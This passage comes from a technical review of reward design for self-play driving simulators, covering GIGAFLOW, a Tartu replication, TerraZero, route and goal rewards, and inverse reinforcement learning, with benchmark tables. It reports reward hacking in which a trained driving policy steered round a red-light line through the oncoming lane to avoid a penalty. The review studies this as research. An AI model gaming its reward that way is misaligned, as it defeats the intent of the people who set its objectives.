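The lane, motion, reversing and time terms add up every second, so small weights can matter over a long drive. The bonus for forward motion speeds up early learning and helps agents avoid traffic jams. The time penalty encourages them to finish, but it stops when a car is stationary, so agents are more willing to wait at a junction. An agent with a low reversing penalty may make a three-point turn to reach a goal behind it, while one with a high penalty drives round the block.

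An agent with a collision weight of zero still loses 1 unit of reward for a crash at 10 m/s, because the speed-dependent part of the penalty is the same for every agent. It loses nothing for touching another car at a standstill.

The team also made some agents in the training traffic drive worse than the policy. Up to 5% of the agents occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random. Nearby agents cannot tell which ones these are, so the policy has to leave a margin for every agent.

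### One network, many driving styles

GIGAFLOW's policy receives its own reward weights as an input, alongside what it observes of the road. Researchers call this reward conditioning. If $c$ stands for one agent's weights and $o_t$ for its observation, training seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_{c}(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid o_t, c)$$

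The outer average is over the random weights and the inner one is over rollouts. Because the network takes $c$ as input, it can learn a different best action for each set of weights in the same situation.

Randomising the weights without giving them to the policy as input would achieve much less. Most of the reward terms are proportional to their weights, so the policy's average reward would be the same as under the average weights, and training would produce a single driver with average preferences. With the weights as input, one network learns a continuous range of driving styles, and similar styles share most of what it learns. A tester can then choose a style by setting the weights, without further training.

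Whether an agent gains by waiting at a red light depends on its red-light weight and how much the wait reduces the value of its next goal. GIGAFLOW uses a discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, so a ten-second wait reduces that value by about 3%. Ignoring cross traffic and later goals, an agent with a red-light weight below 0.03 does better by driving through. A one-minute wait would reduce the value by 18%, and since the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 18% of the agents would then gain by running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to ten seconds to avoid teaching this impatience, and report that the policy still waits at longer lights in tests.

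To find out which weights matter most, they ran 200 random settings through scenes from nuPlan and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane explained the most variation, followed by the goal radius, the weight on staying centred, and then comfort. Much of the variation is therefore in where on the road a car drives, and less is in how boldly it drives.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, checked the same mechanism in policies trained with a similar reward on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Cars kept closely to the lane position that their weights favoured. A car with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs of cars would include one. The off-road weight had an effect only below 0.25, and above that cars left the road equally rarely.

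Reward conditioning produces variety, but not necessarily the variety found among people, because the designers chose the conditioning ranges and these don't reflect how many human drivers are hasty or timid. Distelzweig and colleagues used the technique to make aggressive, normal and cautious traffic from one network. This is useful for stress tests even if real streets don't contain those styles in equal shares.

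### What 1.6 billion kilometres of practice achieved

A full GIGAFLOW training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The team estimates that training costs less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the full run under $8,000. In a test where several motorway lanes narrow to one, agents crashed early in training, then learned to merge from the nearest lane, and merged reliably from every lane only after about 90 million kilometres.

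The team then tested the finished policy on three benchmarks without training on any of their data. It beat the best earlier systems by 3 to 9 points out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes, and by 93.8 to 92.2 on nuPlan's standard validation scenes with reactive traffic. In Waymax, a simulator that replays WOMD scenes, it collided in 0.43% of 44,097 scenes, compared with 4.59% for a cloned policy and 0.61% for the logged human drivers. The team watched all 187 collisions and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the rest came from IDM cars swerving into it or from scenes that began with two bounding boxes overlapping.

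Those tests support the claim of robustness, but the abstract's phrase "amidst human drivers" is an overstatement, because IDM controlled the other vehicles' acceleration and braking in both nuPlan and Waymax. Waymax kept them on the paths human drivers had taken, while in nuPlan they started from logged positions and followed the lane centre lines. Distelzweig and colleagues also point out that simple lane following with a collision check is enough to score well on that nuPlan set.

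The best-known figure comes from a test in GIGAFLOW's own simulator, where the agents averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For reference, the team notes that US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But all 50 cars in each simulated world were copies of one policy with their reward weights set for caution, and the team removed the random disturbances to their motion. The result shows that careful copies can avoid one another for very long distances, but it is weak evidence about how they would drive among people.

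The results are more modest on closeness to human driving. In Waymax, the policy's average distance from the log was 5.87 metres, compared with 2.26 metres for the cloned policy. The hand-written-reward policy also drove 7% further than the humans had in the same time. It scored 0.619 on the 2023 version of WOSAC, where that year's competition winner scored 0.645, the logs scored 0.722, and a policy that never moves scored 0.501.

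Among the individual features, GIGAFLOW scored 0.947 on collisions, the same as the motionless policy. It scored 0.26 on speed, which requires driving as people do, against 0.44 for the winner and 0.56 for the logs. Two details of the entry also affect how to interpret the total score: a scripted controller moved the pedestrians, and the team added small random shifts to all positions to imitate sensor noise, which alone raised the score by about 0.02.

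### A second attempt on a real city map

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu followed GIGAFLOW's approach, aiming to run the policy on a real car in their city. They replaced the synthetic maps with a detailed map of Tartu that contains 436 kilometres of lanes. Their reward had nearly the same terms as GIGAFLOW's. They trained two kinds of network, and the transformer was the better one.

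Both performed much worse than GIGAFLOW. CARLA's driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. The table gives infractions per kilometre.

| CARLA routes | System | Driving score | Route completed | Red lights run | Stop signs run | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official test routes | GIGAFLOW | 93 | 97% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
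| Official test routes | Tartu transformer | 29 | 84% | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| LAV | GIGAFLOW | 99 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LAV | Tartu transformer | 17 | 80% | 3.66 | 2.13 | 0.04 |
| Longest6 | GIGAFLOW | 92 | 99% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Longest6 | Tartu transformer | 23 | 67% | 2.82 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The transformer hit other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did. It lost most of its points at traffic lights and signs, and some through wrong turns and blocked junctions.

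The team watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. About 84% came from a mismatch between CARLA's rule and the training reward. CARLA counts a violation if a car has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, whereas the training reward penalised only touching the line on red. The other 16% were reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward in a way the designer did not intend. In the training world, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The policy had learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane, which avoided the red-light penalty. The reward also penalised facing against the lane, but that penalty was apparently too small to prevent this.

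The stop-sign violations had a simpler cause. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop lines from give-way lines, and most are give-way lines, so the team did not penalise crossing either. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, the car had no other vehicle to respond to, so stopping would have delayed it for no benefit. In another 24%, it stopped for traffic, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

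GIGAFLOW's near-perfect record at stop signs is hard to explain from its published reward. The main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the description of the reward terms covers only red lights. Sisask and colleagues could not resolve this conflict. Scale may explain part of the difference between their results and GIGAFLOW's, since their networks had a tenth of the parameters and their transformer trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. But more training would not obviously teach a car to stop at an empty junction if the reward has no penalty for running the stop sign.

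### Which traffic rules emerged

The Tartu team then staged situations on their own map to see which rules the transformer had learned. It had learned to turn from the correct lane, and in 127 of 128 trials that began in the wrong lane, it changed lanes before turning. The timing was odd, though, because it usually changed lanes almost at once for a right turn but waited until one to three seconds before a left turn.

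The policy had learned to settle which car went first, but not to follow the priority set by stop lines. In 63 trials, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if neither slowed down. No trial ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way to the car from the side road, the reverse of the legal rule. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one trial.

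At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 trials. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of trials, drove past in front of them in 15%, and passed behind them in 71%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which brings the total to 85%. Pedestrians might not consider this yielding, since a car that aims for the space just behind someone avoids a collision without giving way in the ordinary sense.

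In these results, the policy follows conventions that the map and the reward already contain. Waypoints come from a graph of legal lane connections, which probably explains why the policy uses the correct turning lanes. Conventions that exist only among drivers, such as who waits for whom, appear only partly or not at all.

### TerraZero writes in more rules

One response is to add the missing rules to the reward. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) does this for the simulation company Applied Intuition. It keeps GIGAFLOW's basic terms and adds a fixed penalty of 5 for running a stop sign and a penalty of at least 3 for running a red light. A car clears a stop sign by staying below a threshold speed for a set time. The red light penalty applies when the car's path crosses the stop line on red.

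They also tried to keep the shared policy from learning habits that work only among copies of itself. Besides randomising weights and vehicle handling, they added scripted vehicles, such as IDM cars with different driving styles, parked cars and crashed ones. The maps came from real cities, but the starting positions and goals were random, and training used no human trajectories.

On the 2023 version of WOSAC, TerraZero scored 0.632 against GIGAFLOW's 0.619. The real difference is probably smaller, because that TerraZero policy had trained on Waymo's maps and GIGAFLOW had not. A TerraZero policy trained only on nuPlan's maps scored 0.625, a lead of 0.006. However, TerraZero's learned policy also controlled the pedestrians, whereas GIGAFLOW used a script for them. TerraZero's collision score was slightly higher, at 0.97 against 0.95, but their speed scores were nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.26,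 so the extra rules and real maps did little to make the cars drive at human speeds.

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues also compared vehicles using the 2024 version of the metric. The PPO policy in their comparison learned from a task reward alone and, unlike TerraZero, used logged endpoints as goals. The fine-tuned imitation model CAT-K served as a reference.

| Method | Realism score | Kinematic score | Collisions | Off-road | minADE |
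|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, task reward alone | 0.710 | 0.327 | 3.8% | 5.3% | 12.73 m |
| TerraZero | 0.740 | 0.412 | 0.6% | 3.7% | 6.07 m |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 0.490 | 6.0% | 9.0% | 1.47 m |

TerraZero collided a tenth as often as CAT-K and scored 0.026 lower on realism. The gap comes from how the cars move and where they are on the map. TerraZero scored slightly higher on interactions with other road users, at 0.797 against 0.792, helped by its low collision rate. Even its closest rollouts were four times as far from the log as CAT-K's. Some of that distance is unavoidable when goals are random, because a car heading for a different exit soon ends up far from its recorded position. TerraZero's realism score was lower for pedestrians and cyclists, at 0.688.

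In another experiment, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues trained a policy only on US maps, where traffic keeps to the right, and tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It scored 0.747 for realism, practically the same as the 0.748 of a policy whose training maps included Singapore. The team calls this emergent left-hand driving, but the lanes on the map have directions and the reward penalises driving against them, so the policy did not have to infer which side to drive on from other cars' behaviour. It learned to follow lane directions, which is useful because this carries over to a new country.

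### Does natural driving emerge from self-play?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues claim that "robust and naturalistic driving emerges entirely from self-play". The evidence for robustness is good. Policies that never trained on human driving beat specialised systems on several benchmarks, coped with unfamiliar maps and noisy observations, and collided far less than imitation models. The researchers could also generate rare situations at will, whereas a log contains only a few. These advantages are useful to anyone who needs simulated traffic without unintended crashes.

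The word "entirely" is harder to defend. The paper calls its reward minimalistic, but the reward specifies which way agents should face, where they should sit in the lane, how hard they should brake and when they should stop for a light. The designers therefore supplied much of what looks natural in the result. The sparse reward used by Cornelisse and colleagues is a purer test of emergence, and they do not claim that it led to human-like driving.

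The more fundamental objection to a hand-written reward is that several conventions can satisfy it. Suppose two cars reach a junction together, and each receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal on the far side. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of a tenth of a second, the car that goes first arrives after five seconds and earns 0.61, while the one that waits arrives two seconds later and earns 0.49. They crash if both go, and if both wait they lose time and face the same choice again. If one car habitually goes and the other waits, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so the arrangement is an equilibrium. Swapping the roles gives another equilibrium with the same total reward of 1.10.

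Human drivers choose between these equilibria by law and custom, which let the car on the main road go first. Self-play can settle on a convention based on any cue that both cars observe, such as which is slightly closer or faster. More training makes the policy better at following the convention it has found, but does not push it toward the human one. The Tartu junction trials closely match this account. The cars never collided, but the car that should have yielded went first more often than not.

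For a simulator, this matters more than a slightly unnatural speed. A planner that rightly keeps going on the main road could meet a side-road car whose training partners usually gave way. Whether or not the simulated car braked in time, the test would be little evidence of how the planner would perform among people. Chang and colleagues likewise warn that policies trained only to maximise reward may fail to coordinate safely with humans. Random weights and scripted neighbours make a policy less dependent on its own copies, but the policy does not learn from them which convention people use.

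A designer can write some of these conventions into the reward, as TerraZero does for stop signs. A penalty for driving through a junction on red would close the loophole at Tartu's traffic lights. Other conventions are difficult to define. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has given way at a line, and they suggest combining self-play with human driving data for behaviour of that kind.

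## How are agents kept to a goal or a route?

A simulated car that is only penalised for colliding or leaving the road can get a perfect score by never moving. If it is also rewarded for reaching a destination, it has to drive to get the highest score. The destination also settles choices that the rest of the scene leaves open, such as whether to turn left or go straight on at a junction. Similarly, a model trained to imitate driving logs has to guess why a driver turned left, because the logs show the turn but not where she was going.

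### Where the destination comes from

GIGAFLOW and TerraZero draw destinations at random, but most simulators built on recordings take them from the log. Cornelisse and colleagues used each car's last logged position, and Ahmadi and colleagues did the same when they added goals to SMART. This is convenient because a real driver reached that position from the same start, so the goal is feasible.

A goal taken from the recorded trajectory gives the agent part of the future that it is supposed to simulate. Suppose every scene lasts eight seconds, and a car is waiting at a red light with its goal 40 metres past the stop line. A policy can learn that such a goal means the light is about to change. On an open road, it can infer from a goal 80 metres ahead that the recorded driver averaged 10 m/s.

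Some designs give agents more information about the logged future than its endpoint. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) sets each agent's speed limit and its target speed at the goal to the highest speed in its logged trajectory plus a tolerance. *Promptable Closed-loop Traffic Simulation* (2024) labels agents in WOMD with goal points that specify both a time and a place, although a user can leave any agent without a goal point.

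Whether the leak is a fault depends on the purpose. A tester who reruns a recorded scene with a new planner usually wants the other cars to head where they originally went. But in a comparison of how well models reproduce human driving from one second of history, an agent that knows its endpoint has an unfair advantage over one that does not.

### Four ways to reward it

The simplest design is a terminal bonus. If $\hat{x}_t$ is the agent's simulated position and $g$ its goal, the reward is

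$$r_t = w\,\mathbb{1}\left[\lVert \hat{x}_t - g\rVert < 2\text{ m}\right]$$

Sisask and colleagues used a series of waypoints as goals and gave a car a reward of 0.25 for each one it passed within a radius drawn at random between 1 and 3 metres.

A second design pays for progress along a route, so the agent does not have to wait until the end for its first reward. *CaRL* (2025), which trains planners for the ego, uses

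$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed in this step. The factors $p$ reduce the payment for faults such as uncomfortable driving, and $T$ is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation. The payments for a completed route add up to the same total however long the car takes, apart from discounting and those factors. A car that strays more than 30 metres from the route ends its episode with no extra penalty, but it loses all the progress it could still have made.

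The third design penalises distance to the side of the route, $d_t$, either in proportion or only beyond a threshold $D$:

$$r_t = -c\,|d_t| \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_t = -c\,\mathbb{1}\left[\,|d_t| > D\,\right]$$

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* includes the offset from the lane centre among its reward terms. *MindDrive* (2025), which drives the ego vehicle using camera images and language, applies its route penalty only when the vehicle is 30 metres from its route. This threshold is lenient, because a car that turns off its route at a right angle and drives at 8 m/s takes almost four seconds to reach it, and a car in the wrong lane never does.

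The last design compares the agent with the log moment by moment. If $x_t$ is the logged position at step $t$, then

$$r_t = -\lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t\rVert$$

A trajectory loss is a training term that penalises distance from the logged position at each moment. A route loss, of which the lateral penalty is the clearest example, penalises leaving an assigned route without fixing when the agent has to reach each point on it.

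### A car that waits two seconds

The difference between the two matters when a car has to respond to something that was not in the log. Suppose a recorded car drives at a steady 10 m/s for eight seconds. In simulation, the ego pulls out ahead of it after one second, where the log had no car. The simulated car stops for two seconds to let the ego go, then continues at 10 m/s in the same lane. Even if it stopped and restarted instantly, it would stay 20 metres behind its logged position. Braking at 4 m/s² and accelerating at 2 m/s² would add another 37.5 metres by the time it was back at 10 m/s.

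With instant stopping and 80 steps in the scene, the four designs treat the car as follows.

| Reward term | If the car matches the log | If the car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus at the logged endpoint | Full bonus | None, because the car is 20 m short when the scene ends |
| Progress along the route | 100% | 75% |
| Distance to the side of the route | No penalty | No penalty |
| Distance from the logged position | No penalty | Penalty at 70 of the 80 steps, for an average distance of 15 m |

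More than four-fifths of the total trajectory penalty comes after the wait, when the car is driving normally again. The agent can reduce the penalty by speeding up to 15 m/s for four seconds to catch up with a position that no longer matters, or by not waiting at all. If the car drives straight through the ego, the trajectory loss is zero, so a separate collision penalty has to outweigh everything the agent loses by waiting.

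Progress and goal rewards fall between these extremes. With more time, the waiting car would finish its route and collect nearly all of the reward. It misses the goal bonus only because the scene ends when the recorded car reached the endpoint. To arrive on time after waiting, it would have to average 14 m/s for the last five seconds. Taking both the endpoint and the deadline from the log therefore works like a trajectory loss applied to the final moment.

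The lateral penalty has the opposite weakness. It is zero for a car that stops on its route and stays there, so it has to be combined with something that makes the car drive at a sensible speed.

The waiting car illustrates why Ahmadi and colleagues object to rewarding closeness to the log. Their argument applies even without a new ego, because a model that samples its actions at random will drift away from the log anyway. In their tests, a reward based on minADE did not make SMART's traffic more realistic.

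### When the logged position is still a valid target

In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) build a successful ego planner on a trajectory loss, training one car while all the others replay the log. They write that with reactive traffic their reward "would not be well-defined", because any deviation by the ego would change what the other cars do, and the logged path would no longer show how to drive among them. The reward could still be computed, but there would be no reason to maximise it.

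Their reward has a position term and a speed term, each between 0 and 1:

$$r_t = 0.7\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{3}\,\frac{\lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t\rVert}{\kappa_t+\epsilon}\right) + 0.3\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{4}\,\lvert \hat{v}_t - v_t\rvert\right)$$

Here $\hat{v}_t$ and $v_t$ are the simulated and logged speeds, $\kappa_t$ is the distance the logged car moved in the last step, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\kappa_t$ allows larger errors at higher speeds. An episode ends with a penalty of 1 if the car collides, leaves the road or drives at more than twice the logged speed.

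The exponential makes this reward more forgiving than a plain distance penalty. A car that has fallen far behind can lose no more than its position reward, and it regains the speed reward once it returns to the logged speed. The exponential also discourages compromise between two reasonable paths. If drivers pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, a policy that aims for the middle has the same expected distance from the log as one that commits to a side, so a linear penalty does not distinguish them. With the exponential, if the middle is three times $\kappa_t$ from either path, aiming for it earns a position score of 0.37, while committing to a side earns 1 when the logged driver took that side and 0.14 otherwise, an average of 0.57.

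On nuPlan's standard validation scenes with IDM traffic, the planner scored 86.5 out of 100, compared with 83.3 for the best earlier imitation planner and 32.4 for a cloned policy with the same network. It scored 84.9 without the speed term, 82.7 with an inverse distance in place of the exponential, and 47.6 with the raw distance. Canevaro and colleagues attribute the last result to unstable training. Another possible cause is that a raw distance penalises every step. With their discount factor of 0.7, a car that stayed one metre from the log would lose more than 3 in total, whereas a car that crashed would lose 1 and end the episode.

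These results show that a trajectory loss can produce a planner that copes with traffic it did not train with, although IDM is an easy test. They do not transfer directly to sim agents. The log is a consistent target for a single learner because the other cars still move as they did in the log. When a policy controls every car, each car that deviates changes the situation for its neighbours, whose logged paths may then no longer be sensible.

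### Giving the agent a route as an input

An agent can also receive a route as part of its observation, without any reward for following it. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Waymo's ego planner. A search over a map of lanes finds the quickest route to the destination, and the policy receives it as a series of points. The team trained the policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, using behaviour cloning and a discriminator, neither of which measured whether the car stayed on its route.

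The test for leaving the route allows any valid lane along it, so a car can change lanes without failing. On 82,198 logged segments, the best policy left the route in 8.9% of cases without the route input and 0.7% with it, compared with 1.1% for the human drivers. Collisions also fell with the route input, from 1.25% to 0.77%.

Bronstein and colleagues suspected that following the logged route was too easy a test. They picked 18,593 segments for which the search had found more than one route and assigned the policy a route that the human had not been asked to follow.

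| Best policy | Assigned route | Left the route | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without route input | Logged | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Without route input | New | 78.5% | 1.7% |
| With route input | Logged | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| With route input | New | 5.7% | 4.4% |

The policy without route input still stayed on the logged route in 73% of segments. Bronstein and colleagues attribute this to clues such as the recorded motion of other vehicles. Those vehicles had reacted to the original car, so when replayed they leave a gap where it drove. Lane position probably also explains some of the 73%, since a car that starts in a turning lane will usually turn. An agent can therefore appear to follow a route it was never given, and only a test on new routes reveals this.

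The collision rate is higher on new routes partly because the other cars replay logged motion and do not make room. In a separate set of 4,406 busier segments, Bronstein and colleagues replaced the eight nearest road users with learned reactive agents. Collisions on new routes fell from 14.1% to 7.3%, and departures from the route fell from 9.0% to 7.0%. Some routes had therefore been impossible to follow without another driver's cooperation. They still conclude that a route input alone may not be enough, and suggest adding rewards or constraints for following the route.

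*MIXSIM*, by Suo, Wong and colleagues, applied the idea to the surrounding traffic. The goal is to rerun a recorded scene so that a driver who took an exit still takes it, but brakes if the ego vehicle is in the way. For each car, an algorithm finds the sequence of lane segments that best explains its whole logged path. The policy receives this route and chooses the car's acceleration and steering. The route contains no times, so it leaks where the car went but not when.

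Their results on 2,500 urban scenes fit that description. The table compares MixSim with two versions of a similar model, one that receives no route and one that must follow the logged path and controls only its speed. Errors are distances from the logged position after six seconds.

| Agents | Error along the path | Error across the path | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route | 5.32 m | 1.29 m | 1.21% | 1.81% |
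| Fixed to the logged path | 6.09 m | 1.02 m | 1.41% | 4.25% |
| MixSim, with a lane route | 4.86 m | 0.67 m | 1.07% | 1.29% |

Knowing the route halved the error across the path but reduced the error along it by only 9%. Fixing agents to the exact path increased collisions because, according to Suo and colleagues, such a car can't swerve or edge round an obstacle. The same ranking held on 200 simulated motorway scenes in which the ego braked unexpectedly. Replayed cars collided in 2.9% of cases, cars on fixed paths in 1.4% and MixSim's in 1.3%. When an aggressive planner drove the ego, the rates were 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.4%. With only 200 scenes, such small differences are weak evidence that lane routes work better than fixed paths.

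In MixSim, Suo and colleagues train the policy to minimise its distance from the logged positions over a whole rollout, rather than using a route loss. *Promptable Closed-loop Traffic Simulation* does the same but adds penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The objection to trajectory losses is weaker here, because no new ego disturbs the scenes during training. But the agents get no practice in falling behind their logged positions for a good reason, and the loss pulls them back whenever they do.

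### Racing to the goal, then disappearing

A terminal bonus for reaching a goal distorts driving before the goal and doesn't specify what a car should do afterwards. Chang and colleagues observe that agents accelerate unnaturally to collect the bonus sooner. Cornelisse and colleagues remove each car once it arrives because they consider what it should do next "ill-defined". The road then empties as the scene goes on, which makes the later seconds easier for the remaining cars. When Chang and colleagues left the cars in place, most stopped at their goals.

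An agent that vanishes or parks when it reaches its goal would spoil a test of a planner. If the car ahead of the ego vanishes, the ego gets a clear road that no real driver would have had. If that car parks in the lane, the ego faces an obstruction that the recorded driver never caused. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, an agent that reaches its goal restarts from its initial position in an empty copy of the scene. It continues to gather experience there, but it still disappears from the other agents' scene.

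Chang and colleagues' remedy is goal dropout. They train the policy sometimes with a goal in its input and sometimes without one, and give the terminal bonus in both cases. The policy therefore has to learn to drive sensibly without a goal, and a tester can run it without supplying any part of the logged future.

SPACeR found that agents may not need a goal reward if something else gives them a reason to move. Its method pulls the policy towards a pretrained model of human driving, which makes standing still on an open road unlikely. When trained with that pull and penalties for infractions, vehicles scored 0.74 for realism without a goal reward and 0.73 with one. For pedestrians and cyclists, removing the goal reward changed the score from 0.729 to 0.728. These differences are too small to show that goals harm realism. Goals did bring the agents closer to the log, reducing minADE for vehicles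 from 4.7 to 4.1 metres, which is expected when the goal is the logged endpoint.

### Goals as a control for the tester

Ahmadi and colleagues use goals so that a tester can send a particular car left, right or straight on. They start from a SMART model that they have already fine-tuned for realism, and give each rollout the reward

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,R^{\text{realism}} + \lambda\,R^{\text{goal}}$$

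where $R^{\text{goal}}$ is the share of evaluated agents that met their goals and $\lambda$ is 0.1. They tried two definitions of success. A hard goal requires the agent to finish within 2 metres of the point, whereas a soft goal requires it only to pass within 2 metres at some time during the rollout. A car that drives past the point and continues satisfies the soft goal but not the hard one, so the soft version depends less on timing.

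They also compared two ways of telling the agent its goal. One adds the goal's coordinates to the agent's input. The other marks the piece of map that begins nearest to the goal, and if no piece is marked, the agent drives without a destination.

Early in training, agents may seldom reach their assigned goals, which leaves them little to learn from the goal reward. Ahmadi and colleagues address this by adapting hindsight experience replay. They generate several rollouts of a scene, select the most realistic one, and relabel it as though each agent's final position had been its goal. Every selected rollout then contains successes, and the new goals come from the model's own driving rather than from the log. They report no comparison with and without relabelling, so its contribution is unknown.

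The table shows their results on the WOMD validation set, where the goals are logged endpoints. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 scenes with hand-picked alternatives, such as a left turn where the recorded car went straight.

| Goal input | Goal type | Logged goals missed | Realism score | Alternative goals passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 16.6% | 0.7830 | not reported |
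| Coordinates | Soft | 10.5% | 0.7776 | 75.3% |
| Coordinates | Hard | 15.0% | 0.7774 | 68.4% |
| Marked map piece | Soft | 9.2% | 0.7819 | 64.5% |
| Marked map piece | Hard | 13.4% | 0.7827 | 50.7% |

The best variant on logged goals cut the miss rate from 16.6% to 9.2% but lowered the realism score by 0.0011. That loss is small on the metric's scale but is about two-fifths of the 0.0026 that realism fine-tuning had gained on the same scenes.

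On the alternative goals, the ranking changed. Agents given coordinates passed more of them than agents given a marked map piece, and the original SMART model, which received no goal, passed 42.9%. Choosing a method by its results on logged endpoints would have meant picking the one that responds less well to new instructions. Bronstein and colleagues' test on new routes points to the same risk, that a model can score well without relying much on the goal when the goal agrees with everything else in the scene. The alternative test used only 100 scenes and scored only the ego, so its exact percentages are uncertain.

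### Few direct tests of the route term

Most of these experiments vary whether the agent knows its goal or route. Researchers have rarely varied only the penalty for leaving the route. *MindDrive* tests this for an ego planner and reports that a penalty for straying more than 30 metres gave a better balance between decisiveness and caution, but that the tighter limits on exploration held back further gains. *V-Max* (2025) benchmarks the effect of reward shaping more broadly, also for ego policies.

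Canevaro and colleagues provide the nearest equivalent for a trajectory loss. When they removed the rule that ended an episode if the car exceeded twice the logged speed, the planner's score fell from 86.5 to 84.1 with reactive traffic and from 90.4 to 86.9 with replayed traffic. The limit therefore helped, but it restricts only speed relative to the log, so a car could stay within it on the wrong road.

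None of these works compares otherwise identical sim agents trained with a route loss and with a trajectory loss. The case for the route loss in reactive traffic therefore rests mainly on arguments like the one about the waiting car. A fairly simple experiment could test it by training both versions, having an unfamiliar ego pull out in front of them, and recording how often each gives way and whether it then speeds to catch up with its logged position.

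## Can the reward be learned from human driving?

Hand-written rewards leave out conventions that are hard to define, and a trajectory loss ties each car to a logged position that may no longer make sense once the simulation diverges from the log. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can avoid both problems by inferring the reward from recorded driving, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward. IRL looks for a reward that would make the recorded behaviour a good choice. Researchers can then train a policy on this reward in simulation, including in situations that no log contains.

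### Why many rewards fit the same driving

Suppose a logged driver stays two seconds behind the car ahead. She may dislike being close to other cars, or she may keep a long gap to avoid braking hard. A reward based on either motive would produce the same steady gap. But if another car cut in, a driver with the first motive would brake to restore the gap, while a driver with the second would let it reopen slowly. Two rewards can therefore fit the log equally well and still produce different behaviour in the new situations that a simulator creates.

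The standard formulation, which Rahmani and colleagues set out, looks for the reward $r$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H}[r] - \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$$

The first term is the reward that the human policy $\pi_H$ receives, and the second is the most that any policy could receive. The difference can't exceed zero, because the second term's maximum includes the human policy. It equals zero for every reward under which humans drive optimally. These rewards include one that is zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good, and any valid reward multiplied by a positive number. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed for this reason.

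Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, narrows the choice of reward by treating drivers as imperfect. It assumes that a driver follows a trajectory $\tau$ with probability proportional to $\exp r(\tau)$, and finds the reward that makes the logged trajectories most probable. A reward of zero now fits badly, because it makes every trajectory equally probable. But the method still cannot distinguish between two motives that lead to the same actions throughout the data.

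### Scoring whole trajectories

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the maximum-entropy idea to a planner for the ego. Their system, DriveIRL, generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the route, with accelerations from a hard brake to a moderate speed-up. A safety filter removes candidates that could lead to a crash, and a small neural network scores the rest. Training raises the probability of the candidate $\tau^*$ that lies closest to what the human did:

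$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{\exp r(\tau^*)}{\sum_{\tau}\exp r(\tau)}$$

If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three scores does not change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels. All the candidates cover the same length of time, so the planner cannot gain by choosing a shorter one.

The team trained DriveIRL on recordings from Las Vegas and tested it on 3,000 scenes with replayed traffic. Without the safety filter, its collision rate was 0.3%, compared with 0.5% for IDM, and it stayed about twice as close to the human driver's recorded trajectory as IDM did. On the Las Vegas Strip, it drove a real car for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter and 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. Most of the remaining miles were in zones where the safety driver had to take over.

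The learned reward still depends on what its designers chose to measure, because the network receives hand-made features such as time to collision, jerk and distance to the car ahead. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed time to collision, the collision rate rose from 0.1% to 5.5%. They also filtered lane changes out of the data, so the reward covers lane following at a human speed and distance. No one has shown that it would work for a whole scene of simulated agents.

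### Training against a discriminator

Adversarial methods avoid both the candidate list and the hand-made features. They train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability $D(o,a)$ that an observation $o$ and an action $a$ came from the log and not from the simulator. Konstantinidis and colleagues use the following loop:

1. The current policy drives the agents in simulation, and the simulator stores their observations and actions.
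2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of logged and simulated pairs, so that $D$ rises for the logged ones and falls for the simulated ones.
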